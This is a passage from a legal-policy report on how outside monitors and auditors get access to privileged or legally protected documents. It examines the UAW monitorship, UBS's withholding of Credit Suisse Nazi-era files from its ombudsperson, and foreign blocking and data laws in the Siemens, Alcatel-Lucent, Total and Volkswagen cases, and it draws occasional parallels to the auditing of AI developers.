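
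### The exception for meetings

Lawson ordered the union to produce unredacted copies of all responsive documents "without further delay". He did not narrow the search terms.

He made an exception for minutes and recordings of meetings that involve privileged conversations or bargaining strategy, because reading or hearing them is much like attending the meeting. The union may hold these back while its lawyers review them. If it then redacts or withholds any, it must promptly supply a privilege log. The exception does not cover an email in which a board member describes the same meeting to a colleague, even if the email contains much of the same information.

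The monitor may sometimes see even minutes and recordings if this is necessary to eliminate corruption. Lawson pointed out that Chrysler's payments to union leaders had been meant to influence bargaining. The order does not specify how the monitor would show that he needs a particular set of minutes, so the two sides may have to return to court.

### Reading the documents and passing them on

The union had a legitimate interest in keeping carmakers, prosecutors and people suing it from seeing its lawyers' advice. Lawson protected this interest by restricting what Barofsky could do with the documents once he had them.

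The 2021 non-waiver order partly protected the union's privileged documents, but the monitor might still quote a legal memo in a public report or hand it to the Justice Department. Lawson read the 2021 order as also forbidding Barofsky to pass on privileged material without the union's consent. He also required Barofsky to notify the union before sharing anything over which it could plausibly claim privilege, and to give it a reasonable time to object. If the union objects, Barofsky may not give the document to anyone, including the government, unless the court allows it.

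This also makes the legal review much smaller. The union's lawyers had to check perhaps 100,000 records before the monitor could begin under the union's approach. If the monitor wants to quote 40 emails in a report under Lawson's approach, they check only those 40. Barofsky had no such non-waiver order in his dispute with the bank UBS, which kept privileged files from him.

The procedure still has drawbacks for the union. Barofsky can't forget advice he has read, and it may lead him to other evidence he is free to use. Officers who expect him to read their emails may also be less frank with their lawyers, which is the harm the privilege exists to prevent.

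The limit on sharing documents with the government became more important in 2026. Billet (2026), a policy researcher at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business and often opposes unions, cited reports in July that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury investigation into allegations against Fain. If the union objects, prosecutors can't simply get its privileged files from the monitor.

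### How far the ruling reaches

Lawson was interpreting one unusual decree, and other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling. His main argument depends on the monitor having the president's authority, which corporate monitors seldom have. TD Bank's monitor doesn't have it, and the bank's agreement expressly lets the bank withhold documents over a potential privilege claim, so a judge could hardly use Lawson's reasoning to override that clause.

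The argument from *Weintraub* is more general, because managers have a motive to misuse the privilege whenever an outsider is investigating them personally, whatever the terms of the monitorship agreement. It would support an AI auditor who was checking whether executives had concealed a dangerous test result, but it offers much less support for a routine audit where nobody suspects the developer's managers of wrongdoing. Even an auditor investigating executives would need a contract or a law that granted access, because *Weintraub* concerns a trustee whom the law had already put in charge.

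Separating access from onward disclosure is the easiest part of the ruling to copy. A developer could agree to give an auditor its internal safety reports immediately if the auditor agrees to give notice before quoting them. But without a federal case, the developer would have no non-waiver order, so it would still risk losing the privilege over any legal advice in the reports. The method also works less well for model weights, because a notice requirement can't stop a thief from copying them off the auditor's computers.

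### What the monitor did with the documents

The union soon complied with part of the order. Barofsky (2025), in *Monitor's Eleventh Status Report*, told the court on 13 January that the union had produced in full several hundred documents it had previously redacted. When he asked the union in April to confirm that it had produced everything, it said it had not. Some relevant documents arrived only on 9 May, almost five months after the order.

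In June Barofsky reported anyway, in the UAW Monitor's *Monitor’s Twelfth Status Report* (2025), which drew on about 128,000 documents and interviews with 32 people. He concluded that the accusations against Mock were almost entirely unsupported and that Fain had taken eleven departments from her in retaliation for her strictness about expenses. He upheld only one complaint, that she had wrongly substituted her own choice of strike signs. He disclosed in a footnote that the union still had not produced certain text and WhatsApp messages from about five people. He published without them because Mock had waited too long for exoneration, and he promised an update if new documents affected his findings. He could not finish the embezzlement investigation, again because documents were missing.

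The update came in December 2025, after the union produced more than 400 further documents. Barofsky had already found that Fain's office heavily influenced the internal compliance report against Mock. The new documents showed that two of Fain's aides had rewritten it "almost entirely", adding false allegations and leaving out facts that would have cleared her, as the Arizona Daily Star reported. They also showed that at least 123 texts had disappeared from Fain's phone, all from periods Barofsky was investigating. In some of the missing texts, Fain told a regional director to propose the motion against Mock. Fain suggested that he might have accidentally deleted the texts along with spam, or that someone else had used his phone. Barofsky found that neither explanation fit the pattern of deletions.

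Barofsky had reached the right conclusion in June without the missing messages, but he had understated how far Fain's aides had gone and missed the destruction of evidence. The messages also affected what the union did. In June he had recommended that it give Mock her departments back, which he apparently had no power to order, and the board ignored him. After the new evidence came out, Fain agreed to restore both Mock and Boyer. The compliance director had resigned in September, shortly after Barofsky interviewed her and confronted her with the new documents, and Fain's chief of staff resigned in December.

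Lawson's order could not restore deleted texts. Barofsky recovered them only because the other people in the conversations still had copies. An AI developer may hold the only copy of its deployment logs, so an auditor's right to read them is of little use unless the developer must also preserve them.

In April 2026 Barofsky found that Fain's office had deliberately made false charges against Mock over the union's investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAW Head Falsely Accused Official of Wrongdoing, Filing Says* (2026). He also found weaknesses in how the union managed the investments, including in Mock's own office. In June he concluded that none of Fain's seven stated reasons justified removing Boyer. Miami Herald's *Watchdog accuses UAW's Fain of 'preferential treatment,' retaliation* reports that Barofsky put off a decision on discipline and withheld some details while he consulted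 the union and the Justice Department.

Fain accused Barofsky of holding a political grudge. After the board called for a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2023, Barofsky phoned Fain with personal concerns about the union's position. He later forwarded the board a complaint about a local branch's ceasefire statement, acknowledging that the subject was outside his jurisdiction. He opened his investigation the same month. The June 2026 report also came out just after the union nominated its candidates for president, with Boyer running against Fain. The union democracy lawyer Cathy Highet objects in Labor Notes' *On Eve of Election, UAW's Shawn Fain Stands Up to Government Monitor* (2026) that a monitor who can bring charges is "a prosecutor, not a judge".

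A grudge would not explain the missing texts or the rewritten report. But the phone call was a serious mistake for someone with access to the union's private messages and the power to charge its leaders. It gave Fain a reason to dispute everything Barofsky found afterwards. In October 2026 the members re-elected Fain by a huge margin. *The Militants’ Victory at the UAW* (Meyerson, 2026) describes the result as a vote of confidence in his leadership.

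## UBS and Credit Suisse: a bank withholds privileged files from its ombudsperson

Barofsky is also the ombudsperson overseeing an investigation into the Nazi-era accounts of Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that UBS took over in 2023. He works under a private engagement letter, with no consent decree to enforce and, unlike in the union's case, no non-waiver order to reassure UBS. UBS gave him nearly everything he asked for until October 2025, when it began withholding files that came from Credit Suisse's lawyers.

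### Hired, dismissed and rehired

In 2020 the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights group, alleged that Credit Suisse had kept accounts for Nazis in Argentina that probably held assets looted from Holocaust victims. The bank hired the consulting firm AlixPartners to search its archives and, in June 2021, hired Barofsky to review and report on the search. According to Bloomberg's *UBS Hits Back Over Nazi-Accounts Probe Amid Senate Pressure*, the bank dismissed him a year later as his investigation expanded. His report of February 2023 listed the questions he could not resolve, including whether Credit Suisse had hidden other accounts from earlier investigators.

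UBS rehired Barofsky in November 2023, after pressure from the US Senate. In *Questions for the Record*, Barofsky (2026) told senators that he had insisted on unfettered access to the archives this time, but that he and UBS did not specifically discuss privileged documents. This caused no problems for nearly two years. The first batch of documents he received included a legal advice memo from Credit Suisse's outside lawyers, and UBS let him refer to it in a letter to a Senate committee.

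The dispute began with files from the 1990s, when a commission of historians led by Jean-François Bergier and a committee led by Paul Volcker, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, examined what Swiss banks had done during the Second World War. Holocaust victims were suing the banks in New York at the same time. Credit Suisse's lawyers directed its internal investigation, so its historical research became mixed with its litigation papers. An AI developer's files would be mixed in the same way if its lawyers ran the inquiry into a safety incident.

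From August 2025, Barofsky's team and AlixPartners opened some of these boxes together in the archive, and UBS did not object. AlixPartners agreed on 25 September that the boxes from the victims' lawsuit were relevant and that the bank should scan them. On 16 October UBS told Barofsky's team that lawyers would first review the scans and withhold or black out anything privileged.

Barofsky and UBS disagree about the reason for the change. Barofsky testified that it came shortly after he told UBS that the Senate Judiciary Committee was considering a hearing, in testimony Grassley quoted on the Senate floor (*Grassley Urges UBS to Drop Obstruction in Nazi-Linked Credit Suisse Investigation*, 2026). UBS, in its *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2026), attributed the change to his request for a large volume of litigation files. Both explanations could be true, since the request and the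 prospect of a hearing seem to have arrived within weeks of each other.

### What the engagement letter promised

No clause in the engagement letter plainly settles whether UBS may withhold a privileged document, so each side relies on different parts of the letter.

| Clause | Barofsky's reading | UBS's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will impose "no restrictions other than those required by law" on his access to documents | This covers privileged documents, and UBS has cited no law that forbids sharing them | The letter does not require UBS to share privileged material |
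| He gets "assisted access to all relevant systems", as well as the archives, as needed for his duties | He may look in the archives himself to test the bank's work | He oversees the bank's investigation and may not run a separate one |
| The bank must take reasonable steps to make outside vendors cooperate, "except as protected by applicable privileges" | The drafters knew how to write an exception for privilege and did not give the bank one | The clause is further evidence that the letter preserves privilege |
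| If he "is granted access" to privileged information, he may not claim that this waives the privilege | This protects documents the bank has already given him | UBS can decide whether to grant access |

Barofsky has the stronger textual argument, mainly because of the vendor clause. His reading also fits how UBS behaved for two years, although the bank replies that voluntarily sharing some privileged material did not waive its right to withhold the rest. UBS's best point is the word "granted", which would be an odd choice if he were entitled to everything. The bank also gets some support from the clause requiring it to state in writing its particular reasons for anything that "cannot or will not be provided", because "will not" suggests that the parties expected some refusals that no law required. A court might also hesitate to find that a company had waived its privilege through general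 language about cooperation.

Neither side has emphasized the word "assisted", but it would matter to an AI auditor. Assisted access to a model could mean that the developer's engineers run the auditor's tests and hand over the results, which is much less access than letting the auditor work with the weights.

The letter requires disputes to go to binding arbitration. Senators asked whether anyone had used this clause for the privilege dispute, and UBS answered in March 2026 that it had not. There is no public sign that Barofsky has either. An arbitrator could at least have decided what the contract means. If the arbitrator had ordered UBS to hand over the files, the bank could have argued in later lawsuits that it disclosed them under compulsion, which courts are less likely to treat as a waiver of privilege. Without a ruling, the bank that is paying for the investigation decides what its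 overseer can read. UBS correctly stressed in May that Barofsky is not a "government-appointed monitor".

### How much UBS withheld

Robert Karofsky, the president of UBS Americas, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 3 February 2026. He said the privileged material came to fewer than 150 documents, compared with more than 16.5 million that the bank had provided, or fewer than one for every 110,000 provided (Karofsky, 2026, *Testimony of Robert Karofsky, President of UBS Americas*).

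However, UBS was counting each scanned file as one document, even if it was a binder of hundreds of separate papers. Barofsky's team had complained about this on 21 January and asked for a page count. The figure of 150 was also premature. UBS had put the total at about 290 on the day of the complaint, and reached 150 by deciding to release 140 documents, which Barofsky did not receive until about 4 March. By then UBS had told senators that the total was again approaching 300, but on 10 March its lawyer still told a judge that it was around 150.

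In the 31 March update of his answers in *Questions for the Record* (2026), Barofsky reported that UBS had withheld or redacted about 23,000 pages and that another million were still under review. By 1 May, UBS had withheld more than 22,000 pages and 388,000 were under review, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Withholding 22,000 Pages in Nazi Accounts Probe, Investigator Says*. On 20 May, Barofsky said UBS had withheld more than 27,000.

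UBS had provided about 44 million pages, so 22,000 pages is about 0.05 per cent of the total. This is 55 times the share that the document count implied, but still within the "less than 0.1%" that UBS now cites. The lawyers seem to have reviewed about 600,000 pages between March and May, while the total withheld barely changed. Most of these pages were evidently not privileged, but Barofsky's team still had to wait for them. Testing of the archives stopped for about five months.

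The best evidence of what the withheld pages contain comes from 15 files that AlixPartners examined in February, out of the 72 in which Barofsky's team had found redactions. UBS had redacted 1,967 of the 13,841 pages in those 15 files, or 14 per cent. AlixPartners searched the text under the redactions for the surnames and organisations on the investigation's lists and found 6,044 matches, about three per redacted page.

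Most of the redacted pages and most of the matches come from one binder, "Projektleitung-101" ("Project Management 101"). According to an inventory, it holds the files of a Credit Suisse leader who oversaw the 1990s investigation. UBS had redacted all 1,536 of its pages, which contained 3,585 matches. In the other 14 files, UBS had redacted only 431 of 12,305 pages, but those 431 averaged nearly six matches each. A match alone is weak evidence, because many people share surnames and a lawyer's memo might list fifty suspects without saying anything more about them. Still, the sample shows that the redacted pages are largely about the subjects of the investigation.

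### Why one page can matter

Barofsky says that for many of the accounts, the only surviving proof may be a single document, such as the bank's registry card for a customer. The investigation found the card of Leo Volk, an SS officer and official of the SS's business group. Credit Suisse's investigators had denied in the 1990s that such a record existed, but the card was in their own files.

Barofsky has reported 890 accounts with possible Nazi links. Suppose that the proof of each is on one page, and that UBS withheld one page in 2,000 at random. The chance that Barofsky would receive all 890 pages is (1 − 1/2,000)^890, or about 64 per cent, so he would have a 36 per cent chance of missing the proof of at least one account. In fact, the withheld pages are concentrated in the 1990s files, where the investigation made some of its most important discoveries.

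Missing pages weaken a finding that a man had no account more than a finding that he had one. A single card is enough to show that he had an account, but to conclude that he had none, an investigator has to have looked everywhere his card might be. AlixPartners prepares a binder of evidence for every name it searches, including those for which it finds no account, and Barofsky now receives some of these binders with redactions. He can't properly test a finding of "no account" if he can't read everything AlixPartners relied on.

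UBS says in a statement on its website that it does not withhold anything from before the 1990s, even if it is attached to a privileged document. If so, the original cards should reach Barofsky. Financial Planning's *Senators grill UBS execs over Nazi-accounts investigation* reports his reply that documents from the 1930s and 1940s are going through the privilege review too, because Credit Suisse's investigators collected them in the 1990s. The review could still clear them, but he has no way to check. UBS's outside law firm, Gibson Dunn, now sees the files before he does, and as of 31 March he had received no privilege log. UBS might also treat a 1990s note as privileged even if the card it describes has since disappeared.

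The withheld files matter even more to the question of whether Credit Suisse deceived the investigators of the 1990s. The distinction between facts and communications doesn't help much here, because the fact in dispute is what the bank's lawyers advised it to disclose. In the 1990s files, Barofsky has already found records of one example, Credit Suisse's decision not to publish a finished manuscript about the wartime dealings of another bank, Bank Hofmann, partly for fear of "damages claims by former concentration camp prisoners". UBS argues that, with a few exceptions, what Credit Suisse disclosed in the 1990s is outside the scope of his work.

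### Leads that UBS declined to follow

UBS has also refused access for reasons other than privilege. On 23 February Barofsky asked the bank to search for seven more people and companies, including two companies connected to a network that laundered money for the SS. AlixPartners estimated that the search might take two weeks. UBS accepted that all seven were within the scope of the investigation but refused because it wanted to finish by 31 July. It also refused when Barofsky asked to see the archive documents himself. UBS said it would decide after his final report whether to investigate the names itself.

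He had also found 127 transfers of securities to one German bank that showed signs of being forced transfers of Jewish customers' assets. He asked UBS to pull the registry cards for the accounts, and it declined for the same reason.

The engagement letter allows the bank to narrow the investigation, but Barofsky's report must then give the bank's reasons and assess how the change affected the results. This clause is worth copying because readers will learn that a gap exists, even though the clause can't force the bank to produce a document. The Justice Department's agreement with TD Bank doesn't require similar disclosure when the monitor considers the withholding justified.

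Barofsky has told senators that if the bank continues to withhold the files, he will be unable to certify that the investigation was thorough and complete in the affected areas. He can still report the accounts he has found.

### What UBS asked Judge Korman to do

UBS says it can't share the 1990s legal files because the Wiesenthal Center and others have threatened to sue. In 1999 Credit Suisse and UBS settled the Holocaust victims' lawsuits for $1.25 billion. UBS argues that the settlement covers every claim connected with the Nazi regime, including claims based on facts unknown at the time. The Center endorsed the settlement and agreed not to sue over the conduct it covers, so the dispute now is about what the settlement covers. The bank's legal advice from the 1990s would be valuable evidence for anyone arguing that a claim falls outside it.

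In 2023 Credit Suisse went back to Edward Korman, the federal judge in Brooklyn who had overseen the settlement. Mediation with the Center followed but had failed by January 2026. UBS first wanted Korman to enforce the settlement against the Center, which it accused of instigating a congressional subpoena. It then asked only for a "clarification". Its proposed order would affirm that the settlement "explicitly covers all the subjects of the investigation" since 2020, and that organisations which had endorsed the settlement may not promote public controversy about anything it covers.

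Barofsky feared that this would deter the Center from sending him leads. The Center had been sending them from the start, at Credit Suisse's request. UBS denied that it intended to deter the Center.

Korman denied UBS's request on 7 April. According to American Banker's *Judge denies UBS request in dispute over Nazi-looted assets*, he wrote that UBS wanted "a classic advisory opinion concerning hypothetical events". He had no jurisdiction because federal courts can decide only actual disputes, and UBS had not filed a lawsuit or a motion to enforce the settlement. He did not decide whether the settlement bars new claims. The Center's lawyers, Selendy Gay (2026), welcomed the ruling because it leaves open the possibility of suing over new evidence. The Center told senators in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record* that it had never sued either bank.

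Two days after the ruling, UBS announced that it would withhold the files. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Won’t Release 1990s-Era Files for Nazi Accounts Probe* (2026) reports that the bank had considered sharing them but felt it could no longer take the risk.

UBS's proposed order dealt with liability, and the passages Barofsky quotes do not mention privilege. The order would have reduced the legal risk from the files by making it harder to sue, but it would not have preserved the privilege. A non-waiver order would have protected the privilege without settling what the 1999 agreement covers. UBS does not appear to have asked for one, and it might not have got one, since Korman had just found no live dispute.

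### Whether showing files to an auditor waives privilege

Work-product protection is more likely than attorney-client privilege to survive disclosure to an auditor. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the auditor counts as an adversary or as someone who would pass the material to one.

The leading case on auditors is *United States v. Deloitte*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2010. Dow Chemical had shown its auditor, Deloitte, papers in which its lawyers and an accountant analysed the tax treatment of a partnership. The government, which was in a tax dispute with Dow, demanded the papers from Deloitte. It argued that an independent auditor is a potential adversary because it has to be ready to contradict its client. The court disagreed, because Deloitte was not going to be Dow's opponent in the tax litigation the papers were about and Dow could reasonably expect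 Deloitte to keep them confidential. In 2025 another federal appeals court took the same view of work product in *In re FirstEnergy*, in which shareholders wanted the results of an Ohio electricity company's internal investigations into a bribery scandal.

Barofsky's team sent both cases to UBS at the bank's request, but they help him only in part. The rulings cover work product, and UBS's lawyer described the withheld files to Korman as attorney-client communications. UBS had told Barofsky in January that some of the files were work product, and his argument is much stronger for those. UBS could still reply that files shown to him are more likely to reach an adversary than those shown to Deloitte were, because he writes a public report and exchanges information with the Wiesenthal Center. However, the engagement letter forbids him to disclose privileged material without the bank's consent.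 Neither ruling binds the federal courts in New York, where trial judges have disagreed about whether showing work product to an auditor waives its protection.

The letter's no-waiver clause gives UBS little assurance that its privilege would survive. Barofsky argues that the clause protects the bank because he has promised not to claim that the privilege is lost. But others who did not sign the letter, such as a Holocaust survivor's family, could still make that claim.

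Sharing privileged documents with the government often waives the privilege, even under a confidentiality agreement. Courts usually reject "selective waiver", in which a company discloses privileged documents to one outside party but withholds them from others. The telephone company Qwest gave the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 an appeals court refused to block an order requiring Qwest to give the same pages to shareholders who were suing it. A confidentiality agreement with a private ombudsperson is unlikely to protect the privilege any better than one with the government.

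So UBS's fear is reasonable for letters in which lawyers advised Credit Suisse on the lawsuits, weaker for work product, and weakest for historical research that was merely kept in the lawyers' files. Some of that research may not be privileged. For nearly two years, UBS had also been giving Barofsky privileged papers from the 1990s. If showing him a document waives the privilege, the bank may already have lost it for those papers.

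### Two ways to change the law

In 2006 Congress passed a statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), that lets banks share privileged papers with their regulators without losing the privilege. It covers foreign banking authorities as well as federal and state agencies, so UBS could probably give its 1990s legal files to the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, as part of FINMA's supervision and still claim privilege in American courts. The statute doesn't cover sharing the files with Barofsky, because he is not a regulator.

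A similar statute for AI would let a developer show a government agency its lawyers' assessment of a dangerous test result without waiving privilege against anyone else who might sue. The statute would have to name private auditors explicitly in order to protect disclosures to them. The developer would still lose the privilege against the agency, which might be the body most likely to fine it.

Root's proposed statutory privilege for monitorships goes further, since it would protect what a company tells a private monitor. The UBS case supports her argument that current law discourages candour, because UBS says it considered sharing the files but decided against it because of possible lawsuits. But Root was writing about monitors whom companies accept in settlements with the government. A privilege limited to those monitors would not have covered Barofsky, whom Credit Suisse hired voluntarily,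 and would exclude most AI auditors today.

The risk that a privilege would help hide misconduct is serious here, because the purpose of the investigation is to publish what Credit Suisse did. A sensible version of the privilege would cover the lawyers' words but not the facts in them. Barofsky could then report that an SS officer had an account even if he had learned this from a privileged memo. This rule would be harder to apply to what the bank hid in the 1990s, because he might need to quote the legal advice itself.

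### Swiss secrecy and the final report

Swiss bank secrecy and data protection law limit what the public can read of Barofsky's findings, although he can see customers' names himself. UBS's lawyers checked the names in his February testimony before he submitted it and cleared only some of them. He plans to deliver the final report to UBS in Switzerland with every relevant name in it. If UBS decides it can't lawfully publish the whole text, he will write a second version that anonymizes the remaining people and companies. His engagement letter guarantees that the conclusions in both versions will be his own.

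His 2023 report recommended that the bank ask the Swiss government for permission to publish in full. UBS told him in February 2026 that it thought the government would expect the bank to try everything else first, such as finding customers' heirs and asking them to waive secrecy. UBS has lawyers in six countries working on clearing names for publication. The work is slow because the accounts are more than 80 years old, and some customers may have no living heirs.

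UBS turned down Barofsky's request for more time and told him to deliver the report by the end of 2026. As of early December, the report does not appear to have been published. Ni (2026) found in *Amid UBS probe, Grassley asks Trump to declassify Nazi files* that the bank was still withholding records in late July. That month Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent UBS another 62 questions. Swissinfo's *UBS Pushed by US Senate for New Details on Nazi-Linked Accounts* reported in September that he planned a second hearing but had not set a date. Pressure from senators helped get Barofsky rehired in 2023, but it has not made UBS give him the lawyers' files.

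## Foreign data and secrecy laws: Siemens, Alcatel-Lucent, Total and Volkswagen

Swiss secrecy law stopped Barofsky from publicly naming some Credit Suisse customers, although he could read their names. Monitors who report to American prosecutors can face a worse problem, because sending the report may be a crime. Suppose a monitor in Paris finds an invoice suggesting that a French company bribed a foreign official. The settlement requires the monitor to tell the American prosecutors, but French law may forbid sending them the invoice or even asking for it.

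This conflict is common in bribery cases. The American law against foreign bribery covers any company with securities registered in the United States, including many European ones, and much of the evidence is abroad. *Somebody's Watching Me* (Warin, Diamant and Root, 2011) found that more than 40 per cent of the companies that settled such cases between 2004 and 2010 took on a monitor.

In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts can order a company to produce documents even if doing so would violate the French blocking statute. In deciding whether to order production, judges weigh how important the documents are, whether the same information is available elsewhere, and what each country has at stake. A company that receives such an order may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

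### What each law forbids

France passed Law 68-678 in 1968 and widened it in 1980. Article 1 forbids French nationals, residents and representatives of companies in France from giving foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis forbids anyone from requesting, seeking or communicating these kinds of information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, even if no such harm could result, unless a treaty or another law allows it. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

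French courts have rarely enforced this law. In the best-known case, France's highest court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for a lawsuit in California. Since April 2022, a company that receives a foreign request has had to report it to SISSE, an economic security office in the finance ministry. Within a month of receiving a complete file, SISSE gives an opinion on whether the law applies. The company can show an American judge this opinion, which should carry more weight than a letter from its own lawyers.

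The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, so it covers the names on a work email. Under Article 48, a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Companies can still use the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad. Article 49 lists exceptions, including explicit consent, important reasons of public interest that European law recognises, and transfers needed for a legal claim. As a last resort, a company can make a one-off transfer about a limited number of people for a compelling reason, if it informs the data protection authority. These exceptions are meant for occasional use, so they are poorly suited to a three-year monitorship covering thousands of emails.

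A chapter on cross-border work in *The Guide to Monitorships*, edited by Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli (2019), advises the monitor to sign data-protection agreements with the company and with each of the accountants or data processors the monitor hires. These agreements can allow the monitor to receive the data, but they do not bind the Justice Department. The monitor therefore needs a separate legal ground for sending names to prosecutors, or has to leave the names out.

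Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone to perform an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorisation. Gathering evidence for a foreign proceeding can count as one. The company's consent is no defence, because the article protects Swiss sovereignty and only the Swiss authorities can give permission. Article 273 forbids making business secrets available to foreign authorities, organisations or companies. A company can usually consent to the release of its own secrets, but not those of its customers. Each offence carries up to three years in prison.

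Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It covers any kind of data, however harmless. A monitor's report to the Justice Department would probably need approval if it contained data from a Chinese subsidiary's servers.

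### Siemens: a German monitor with American counsel

Siemens' monitor, Theo Waigel, was a former German finance minister. According to A&O Shearman, he was the first non-American to be appointed monitor in a foreign-bribery case, in 2008. An American law firm assisted him, and Warin was his US counsel. Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2008) told clients that his reports would go to the American authorities.

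Waigel could report to them directly because Germany has no general blocking statute like France's. German data protection and employment law still applied to staff emails and interviews. A German monitor could presumably deal with these rules and with German employees more easily than an American could, and his US counsel knew what prosecutors expected. No dispute over his own access seems to have become public, and the ruling in the 100Reporters case concerned outsiders' access to his papers. The arrangement is evidence that a local monitor can work, but it can't show whether Siemens withheld anything.

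### Alcatel-Lucent and Total: reports through a French authority

France's blocking statute applies to French nationals too, so appointing a local monitor was not enough. In December 2010 the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent and three subsidiaries agreed to pay $92 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the parent company accepted a three-year DPA. Morgan Lewis' *Novel Monitorship Agreement Avoids Violations of French Blocking Statute* (2010) explains that, to avoid violating the statute, a French national would monitor the company and report to French authorities, who would inform the Justice Department. The engineering company Technip had agreed to a narrower version of this arrangement earlier that year.

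The parent company's DPA (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011) made its promised cooperation "subject to applicable law and regulations" and named Article 1 of the French blocking statute. A French subsidiary's plea agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2010) also mentioned labour, data protection and privacy laws. Naming the statute in advance made it harder for prosecutors to treat a refusal based on it as bad faith. TD Bank's agreement likewise makes the monitor's access subject to applicable law.

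Alcatel-Lucent's monitor, Laurent Cohen-Tanugi, said in a company video in May 2012 that he submitted his yearly report to the board and "to the U.S. authorities via the French Ministry of Justice". Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alcatel-Lucent Monitor Questions Morgan Stanley FCPA Declination* quotes the video. Morgan Lewis described a narrower arrangement. It wrote that the French authorities would report "any future infractions", which suggests that they might tell U.S. prosecutors only about violations.

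By the monitor's account, the French arrangement limited what the prosecutors might see but not his own access. He could review the company's files in France and reach his conclusions before any official decided what could leave the country. The ministry could then withhold a passage without changing what he knew. There is no public sign that it did, though prosecutors might not have been able to tell.

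Morgan Lewis expected the arrangement to become standard for French companies. Total's settlement of May 2013 followed it, with a French monitor reporting to the American authorities through a French authority. In 2016 France made its new anti-corruption agency responsible for ensuring that such monitorships respect the blocking statute. The agency itself monitored the bank Société Générale after its 2018 settlement and the aircraft maker Airbus after its 2020 settlement, and American prosecutors did not impose their own monitor on either company. The prosecutors had to rely on a foreign agency's judgement of the compliance programme, which requires more trust than reading a monitor's report that the agency has forwarded.

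### Volkswagen: redactions in the monitor's documents

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had rigged diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Its criminal plea agreement and a civil consent decree with the Justice Department each required an outsider to check its reforms. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, served as the monitor under the plea agreement and the "independent compliance auditor" under the decree.

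The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017) entitled Thompson to any information and documents that he requested or might reasonably need. Unlike TD Bank's agreement, it expressly mentioned databases, as well as the places where Volkswagen tested its cars. The company promised only its best efforts to make employees available for questions. As in TD Bank's agreement, if it wanted to withhold something because of privilege or another law, it had to resolve the matter to the monitor's satisfaction, "consistent with applicable law". That phrase means that Thompson couldn't override German privacy law.

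Thompson published his first report under the decree in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. Reuters' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018) reports that he disagreed with some executives' use of privacy and attorney-client privilege to withhold information, but the passage it quotes mentions only "assertions of privilege and work product". DW's *VW auditor* (2018) adds that he did not get all the documents he wanted.

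The reported evidence is therefore stronger for privilege than for privacy, and it does not identify the missing information. Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal* reported that the nature of the redacted material was unclear. Thompson wrote that he had discussed the redactions with the company "on numerous occasions" and that it had promised to improve. He warned that he could not do his job effectively unless they resolved the issue before his next annual report.

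His team had still reviewed thousands of pages and spoken to hundreds of employees and officers, according to *Still a lot of work to do for VW after diesel scandal*. His first report recorded two violations, both of which Volkswagen had found and reported itself. The company had left required questions out of a staff survey and had failed to notify California before some vehicle tests. According to the report, he identified 176 corrective actions in 2017 and 240 in 2018.

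In 2020 Volkswagen announced that Thompson's third and final audit had found no new violations and that the company had met its obligations under the decree. The announcement does not explain how the dispute over redactions ended. Thompson may have received the documents or decided that he could reach a conclusion without them. He had thought the redactions serious enough to threaten his work, although some of the lawyers' files about the original fraud may not have mattered much for checking reforms such as the separation of product development from certification testing.

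The decree did prevent the company from withholding some of the most important evidence. It had to publish the audit reports in English and German within 21 days. It could redact confidential business information and legally protected personal data, but it could not claim emissions test methods or results as confidential business information. A similar rule for AI would let a developer remove employees' names from an audit report but not safety test scores.

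The decree also made Porsche, a Volkswagen subsidiary, hire an independent emissions tester. For each of three model years, the tester had to pick a car at random from normal production and measure its emissions on public roads in the United States. Three cars are a small sample, but the test didn't depend on documents from Germany, so neither privacy law nor privilege could obstruct it. Black-box access to an AI model has the same advantage, since an auditor who writes the questions doesn't need anyone's personal data. A road test can reveal high emissions without showing who designed the software that caused them, and black-box access has the same limitation.

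Not everything Thompson wrote was published under the decree. The New York Times sued for a report he had made under the plea agreement, and an appeals court upheld the redactions in March 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which filed a brief in the case. After Thompson's work ended, Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024* still described a tension between duties to transfer documents and data protection law.

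### FINMA and the New York judge

When a company says that it can't legally produce a document, a judge can often test the claim by reading the document in private. According to Ziegler's *Supervisory privilege* (2026), the Swiss regulator FINMA barred UBS on 13 October 2026 from giving a New York judge 33 documents from FINMA's supervision of Credit Suisse, even for private review. In the case, UBS has to defend against fraud allegations made about Credit Suisse, according to Ruf's *Streit um UBS* (2026).

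FINMA relied on Article 42c of its governing law, which lets it require banks to get its consent before passing on documents from the supervisory relationship. In FINMA's view, only Swiss courts can review its decision. UBS risks a fine if it disobeys. The Swiss ambassador also wrote to the judge, citing Swiss sovereignty and the courtesy courts owe other countries.

FINMA has a reasonable interest in keeping banks candid, and American bank regulators claim a similar privilege. But the New York judge can't tell whether all 33 documents contain supervisory discussions or whether some could be released in part. A Swiss court could check, though it may be sympathetic to the regulator. In March 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court refused to let three Credit Suisse bondholders see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential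 Files* (2026).

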